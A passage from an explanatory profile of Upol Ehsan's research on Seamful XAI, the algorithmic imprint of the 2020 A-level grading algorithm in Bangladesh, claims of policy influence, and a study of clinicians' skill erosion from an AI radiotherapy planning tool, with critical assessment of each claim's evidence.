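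Ehsan and Riedl doubt that designers can eliminate pitfalls, because they often become visible only after people have used an explanation. They recommend testing explanations on different kinds of users and training both designers and users to recognise the problem. They also want explanations that make people stop and think. For example, a system could ask users what would have happened if one of the values had been different. These proposals are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them. The robot experiment also didn't show anyone coming to harm, because participants only watched videos and never had to act on what they believed.

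### Seamful XAI

One of the paper's suggestions was to stop hiding the places where a system is likely to fail. In *Seamful XAI* (2022), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues developed this suggestion into a design process. The March 2024 version lists Liao at Microsoft Research in Montreal, Passi at Microsoft, and Daumé at both the University of Maryland and Microsoft Research.

The name Seamful XAI comes from an older debate in computing. Designers usually want technology to feel "seamless", so that users never notice how its parts fit together. The computer scientist Mark Weiser argued for "beautiful seams" instead, and later researchers turned revealing them into a design method. Ehsan compares this to a map of the Wi-Fi dead zones in a house, which shows people where not to sit even though it doesn't improve the signal. In Seamful XAI, a seam is a mismatch between what an AI system's designers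 assumed and what happens when people use it.

Ehsan and Riedl give the example of a system trained on data from North America and used in South Asia. If that system scored loan applications, the process could go like this:

1. **Imagine a breakdown.** The team asks what could go wrong after launch. One answer is that the system rejects people who would have repaid their loans.
2. **Find the seam.** The team asks what they would do if they *wanted* this to happen, because causes are easier to list with a definite goal. They might train the system on people with long credit histories, then use it on people who mostly borrow from relatives. They trace the problem to the stage when developers chose the data, and write down the gap: the designers expected formal credit records, and many applicants have none.
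3. **Decide what to show.** The team chooses which seams to reveal and which to hide. A loan officer might see a warning that the score is unreliable for applicants without credit records, and could then look for other evidence or challenge the rejection.

Ehsan and Riedl say that most methods for building responsible AI stop once a team has found the gap, while this method also gives the information to the user. Ehsan told Georgia Tech (2024) that he wanted designers to be proactive, so that they are "not always caught off guard when things happen".

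Forty-three people who used AI in practice tried the process on a virtual whiteboard. They received sample breakdowns and prompts, wrote their own seams, and marked how each one might help a user. Ehsan and Riedl report that the exercise helped reveal an AI's blind spots, gave users more options for action, and helped people anticipate harm. It turned "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns", so that a user would at least know where to start looking. This is good evidence that people can use the method to think of problems. It would take a trial with a working system to find out whether a loan officer who saw the warning would make better decisions.

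The third step also gives designers a lot of power. *PatchLens* (2026), which discusses Seamful XAI alongside the older work on seams, points out that no system reveals everything and that concealment is also a design choice. Some concealment is reasonable, because a screen full of warnings would be useless. But a company also has a commercial reason to hide seams that would deter customers, and doing so comes close to a dark pattern. The process works only if whoever chooses what to hide puts the user first.

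Seamful XAI also depends on what the team can foresee. The designers of the firewall tool could have warned Julie about the backup ports only if they knew the ports existed. Her more experienced colleagues did know, which is a good reason to use Seamful XAI together with social transparency.

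## Work at Data & Society, Harvard and Northeastern

In 2020 Ehsan saw a news report about students in the United Kingdom protesting against A-level grades calculated by an algorithm. Students in more than 160 countries, including Bangladesh, take A-levels before university. According to Georgia Tech's *The Algorithm and the Damage Done*, he wondered why only the British protests got coverage. He found that most of the Bangladeshi students he interviewed were still angry, even though their grades had since gone up.

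Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) gave the name "algorithmic imprint" to what these students were describing, the effects of an algorithm that remain after its owner has withdrawn it. These effects can persist in an organisation's data and routines, in how people treat one another, or in how people feel. Ehsan and Riedl wrote the paper, *The Algorithmic Imprint*, with Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society.

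The team interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers, most of them in Dhaka, starting in July 2021. Interviews averaged 62 minutes, and 44 of the 47 people took part in a second round. The researchers had also held 103 informal conversations since September 2020, partly to win the trust of people who feared retribution. The researchers report that 19 students were with one exam board and eight with the other, but they do not account for the remaining six.

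### The 2020 grading algorithm

Two British boards run A-levels in Bangladesh. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, one of them, Cambridge International Examinations, cancelled its exams in the UK but not abroad, then cancelled them everywhere three days later. The boards replaced the exams with three things:

1. **A teacher's grade**, based on evidence such as classwork and mock exams.
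2. **A ranking** of the school's students in each subject, with no ties.
3. **A statistical calculation**, which adjusted the teachers' grades using the ranking and the school's past results.

Only the calculation was an algorithm in the usual sense, but it couldn't run without the other two. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, wanted to prevent grade inflation. Put simply, its method used a school's past results to decide how many students should get each grade, then assigned the grades in order of the ranking. If students had tied at the boundary between two grades, there would have been no way to choose between them.

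This was a poor fit for Bangladesh. Students there often study mostly in the last 30 to 60 days before the exams, so their earlier work is a poor predictor of how they would have done. Few of the schools kept careful records, and some made up for it by setting years' worth of past papers at short notice. Some students copied from the answer keys and felt this was fair in the circumstances. Teachers traditionally mark mock exams harshly to make students work harder, and many assumed the algorithm would raise their grades to compensate. The boards did not explain the calculation until around 31 July, six weeks after teachers had submitted their grades.

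The results came out on 11 August, and students in Bangladesh risked arrest to protest. They couldn't reach the boards in Britain, so many blamed their teachers. One teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours. On 17 August Cambridge announced that no student would receive a grade below the one their teacher had given. All 33 students in the study ended up with the same or better grades.

### What remained in Bangladesh

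Cambridge went back to the teachers' original grades without asking them to regrade students. All the teachers told Ehsan and colleagues that they would have graded differently without the ranking, and several called its remaining influence "the ghost of the algorithm". The teachers received no pay or recognition for the extra work. Students apologised to their teachers, but many still felt that the boards had treated them unjustly.

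The algorithm still affected grades after it was withdrawn. In England, students kept the algorithm's grade if it was higher than their teacher's. The interviews in Bangladesh point to a less visible effect, which is that the algorithm's demands had already influenced the teachers' grades. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) includes the incorrect statement that the algorithm "had no impact on the eventual grades received by students".

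It's hard to tell how large that effect was. A teacher can rank one student above another and still give both an A, and the paper doesn't identify any grade that the ranking changed. The teachers were answering a hypothetical question about decisions they had made a year or more earlier. In the second round, the researchers presented the idea of an imprint and then asked participants to reflect on it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the idea is useful.

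Some of the harm would have happened anyway, since teachers would still have had to grade students without exams, and many students would have resented it. The strict ranking is the best example of an imprint because, according to the paper, the boards demanded it only to make the calculation work.

Withdrawing an algorithm can also end the pressure to account for it. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Algorithms and Education* describes a disability discrimination claim in England that became unnecessary once Ofqual abandoned the results. Ehsan thinks accountability should continue after that point. He told Georgia Tech that developers should consider lasting effects before deploying an algorithm, and that people it harms might deserve reparations. He didn't explain who would pay or how anyone would measure the damage.

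### The Harvard project

Ehsan's fellowship at Harvard was meant to develop a general method from this one case. Georgia Tech said he would develop a taxonomy of the harms that AI models can cause after people stop using them, and a process for anticipating those harms and intervening. The Berkman Klein Center calls the subject "algorithmic afterlife cycles".

A taxonomy would be useful because the exam case is unusual. The algorithm ran once, in public, and its owners withdrew it within a week. Companies usually retire software quietly, and what remains afterward may be very different from what remained in the exam case. The 2022 paper gives the example of Facebook, which stopped using a facial recognition algorithm but kept models trained with its data.

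Ehsan doesn't appear to have published the taxonomy or the process. Khoury College's list of his recent publications, which runs from 2024 into 2026, includes neither. His main research paper of 2026 gives both Harvard and Northeastern as his affiliations, but it's about harm from an AI system that was still in use.

### Claims of policy influence

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Both of Ehsan's universities say that NIST has incorporated his work into the framework, but they credit different papers. Georgia Tech made the claim while discussing the algorithmic imprint, and Posner, writing for Northeastern, credited Seamful XAI, the method for showing users a system's weak points.

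NIST cites both papers in its Playbook, which it describes as an online companion to the framework. The evidence of influence is stronger for the imprint paper, which is one of four references for the guidance on decommissioning AI systems in the Playbook's *Govern* section. There, NIST suggests that organisations consider how decommissioning contributes to "downstream impacts for individuals, groups and communities".

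NIST's *Measure* cites the paper again, next to advice on involving affected people when a system is changed or shut down. NIST's *Manage* also suggests asking users whether decommissioning has caused harms "that are not visible along the AI lifecycle". NIST doesn't give a source for each suggestion, but these are so close to the paper's argument that the paper probably influenced them.

The case for Seamful XAI is weaker. NIST lists it under security and resilience, among cybersecurity guides, rather than in the references on explainability, where readers would expect it. The entry gives the 2024 journal version, so it was added after NIST released the framework in January 2023.

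A citation shows that someone at NIST considered a paper relevant, but not that organisations have adopted its ideas by changing how they test or retire AI systems. Posner says that several Fortune 500 companies use Seamful XAI to test their generative AI tools, which would count as adoption, but he doesn't name any of them. NIST is also revising the framework and plans to update the Playbook afterwards, so the references may change.

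The evidence for the claim about the United Nations is much weaker. Georgia Tech says that Ehsan's research "has informed the United Nations' algorithmic reparations policies", and Khoury College says it has informed responsible AI policies at the UN and the Mozilla Foundation. Neither names a document or a UN agency, and "informed" could mean anything from a footnote to a draft that Ehsan helped write. Without a UN document that cites him, the claim remains unsupported.

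### Bangladesh's AI strategy

Posner also refers to Ehsan's "efforts to facilitate the development of a national AI strategy in Bangladesh". "Facilitate" suggests that he brought people together or advised them, not necessarily that he wrote the strategy.

It's also unclear which document this refers to. Digital Watch's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* describes a strategy that the government's Information and Communication Technology Division produced in March 2020. The government then drafted a policy in 2024 but never finalised it, according to The Daily Star's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*. DigiBangla Tech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback* (2026) describes a new draft, covering 2026 to 2030, that opened for public comment in January 2026.

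Posner was writing in 2025, so the newest policy is the most likely candidate. SOAS, a university in London, credits its doctoral scholar Nazam Laila with co-drafting and editing that policy alongside "leading national experts". Ehsan could have been one of them, but Posner doesn't say so. The record supports only that he had some part in developing a strategy, and his employer is the source for that.

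### Cancer specialists and the AI-as-Amplifier Paradox

Ehsan's most substantial recent study is about people who use AI every day and fear they are losing their skills. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, posted in January 2026, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues followed a year of AI use in radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation.

The hospital system, which they call Hospital Alpha, has five sites in North America. It had bought "RadPlan", an AI tool that drafts treatment plans. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to destroy the tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The radiation oncologist directs the patient's care, a dosimetrist designs the plan, and a medical physicist adjusts the machines.

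The study had 42 participants: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. Over the year, the researchers conducted 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. They also asked people to draw their changing relationship with the tool as stick-figure comics.

RadPlan succeeded by the hospital's usual measures. Planning became 15 percent faster, and the plans were slightly better. But one dosimetrist who normally drew up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior oncologist, who less often immediately sensed that something was wrong with a plan, said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less skilled at planning by hand. Some staff feared becoming "AI babysitters".

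Ehsan and his co-authors describe an "AI-as-Amplifier Paradox", in which AI improves people's performance while eroding the expertise behind it. They divide the process into three stages. The early changes are "asymptomatic" because results stay good even though people check less. These changes then become "chronic harms" such as lost skill and self-confidence. In the last stage, "identity commoditization", specialists come to feel like interchangeable supervisors of a machine.

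They describe their paper as the first to set out how AI has both effects over the long term. The basic idea goes back at least to the 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation deprives operators of the practice they need for when it fails. Their paper adds a year of observation in one workplace, particularly of the early stage, when nothing appears to be wrong.

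#### What social transparency changed

When staff raised concerns, the researchers added social transparency to RadPlan, so that clinicians could see what colleagues had done with its suggestions and why. Their notes could include things the AI had no data on, such as when a foreign patient's visa limited the choice of treatment. Clinicians said seeing colleagues overrule the AI helped them judge when to rely on it and made them less inclined to approve plans automatically.

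The new feature doesn't seem to have stopped the decline. Staff had used it for several weeks by the third workshop, around the middle of the year, yet by month nine the dosimetrists were describing their lost skills. They might have lost more without it, but the study can't show that. Ehsan and colleagues accept that the feature was only a partial solution.

One oncologist said the feature's records had helped staff catch, in one month, 23 breaches of radiation dose limits that the AI had missed. The team also used such records to resist a staff cut, which had little to do with understanding AI. That may be a good use of them, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise that only clinicians would see the logs, because once clinicians use the logs to defend jobs, managers have a reason to ask for the rest.

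#### Safeguards

Working with staff, the researchers designed a framework with three steps: sense, contain and recover. They then held two more workshops, one with seven new participants from healthcare and one with ten people from software development. Each group invented a scenario and applied the framework to it.

| Setting | Warning sign | Immediate response | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer care | A clinician approves a borderline plan with one click | A colleague reviews it without AI | Record the override and ask another clinician for reasons |
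| Cancer care | A plan has no written reasons from a colleague | Block it until a second clinician justifies it | Save the reviewer's name and reasons with the plan |
| Software | A developer accepts AI-written code without editing it | Two people review it without AI | Log the override |
| Software | The code lacks a test for an unusual case | A developer writes the test by hand | Record the test and its author |

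The groups also proposed monthly practice without AI and a list of tasks that nobody should automate. Under the framework, managers would set aside some of the time AI saves for teaching or practice, and let staff overrule the AI without penalty. Some staff already had their own methods. One ran at least one plan a week without RadPlan, and a physicist started a weekly bet in which whoever best predicted RadPlan's output won a coffee.

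These ideas are sensible and inexpensive, and regular practice addresses the cause of the problem most directly. But the workshops tested whether people found the framework useful for discussing imagined cases, and nobody has yet shown that it preserves skill. A compulsory second review could also become a formality, and one engineer warned that the practices would fail once they turned into "ceremony".

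#### How strong is the evidence?

The study is good evidence that experienced staff felt their skills fading, but much weaker evidence of how much skill they lost, because most of it is self-reported. The only test was an informal exercise in which "a couple of" dosimetrists made a plan without AI during a workshop. They took longer than they used to, but the paper gives no times and doesn't describe a measurement from before RadPlan arrived.

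The study also had no comparison group. Changes in workload or staffing could have affected people's confidence, and repeated discussions of skill loss may have made them notice it more. Some participants wanted evidence that the hospital still needed them, which gave them a reason to stress the AI's failings. But a dosimetrist gains little by admitting that she has become slower, so those admissions deserve some weight.

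Other research makes the finding more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that when endoscopists in Poland worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in about 28 percent of colonoscopies before they had begun using it and in about 22 percent afterwards. That study was also observational, but it measured performance. Hospital Alpha could have done something similar by testing manual planning before the rollout and introducing RadPlan later at some of its five sites than at others. Ehsan and his coauthors propose that future trials compare teams with and without their framework.

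The January paper also has record-keeping errors. It credits quotations to physicists P13 and P14, but its participant table ends at P12. P07 is a physicist in the table and an oncologist in the text, and the third workshop takes place in month six in the main text but month five in the appendix. These are probably editing or interview-coding mistakes, and they don't undermine the main finding, but readers of a study that depends on quotations need to know who said what. Khoury College's publication list has only the preprint, and a later version may correct the errors.

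### Workshops and current role

Between 2021 and 2025, the HCXAI workshops that Ehsan leads at CHI attracted more than 400 researchers, practitioners and policymakers from almost two dozen countries, according to Posner. Saiph Savage, Ehsan's colleague at Northeastern, joined the organisers for the 2025 workshop in Japan, where topics included "XAI hallucinations" and audits of AI systems.

The 2026 workshop was about explainability for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Ehsan organised it with five others, including Justin Weisz, his co-author on the first social transparency paper. Ehsan had begun with the same problem in *Frogger*, though today's agents can send emails and spend money. He also helped organise another 2026 workshop, on misleading AI explanations, at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference.

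Ehsan is faculty lead for responsible AI governance and policy, but Posner doesn't describe his duties, so it's unclear whether he sets rules for Khoury College's own use of AI or mainly represents the college in policy debates. The college lists healthcare and computing in the Global South among his research interests and says he also works as an expert witness for law firms.
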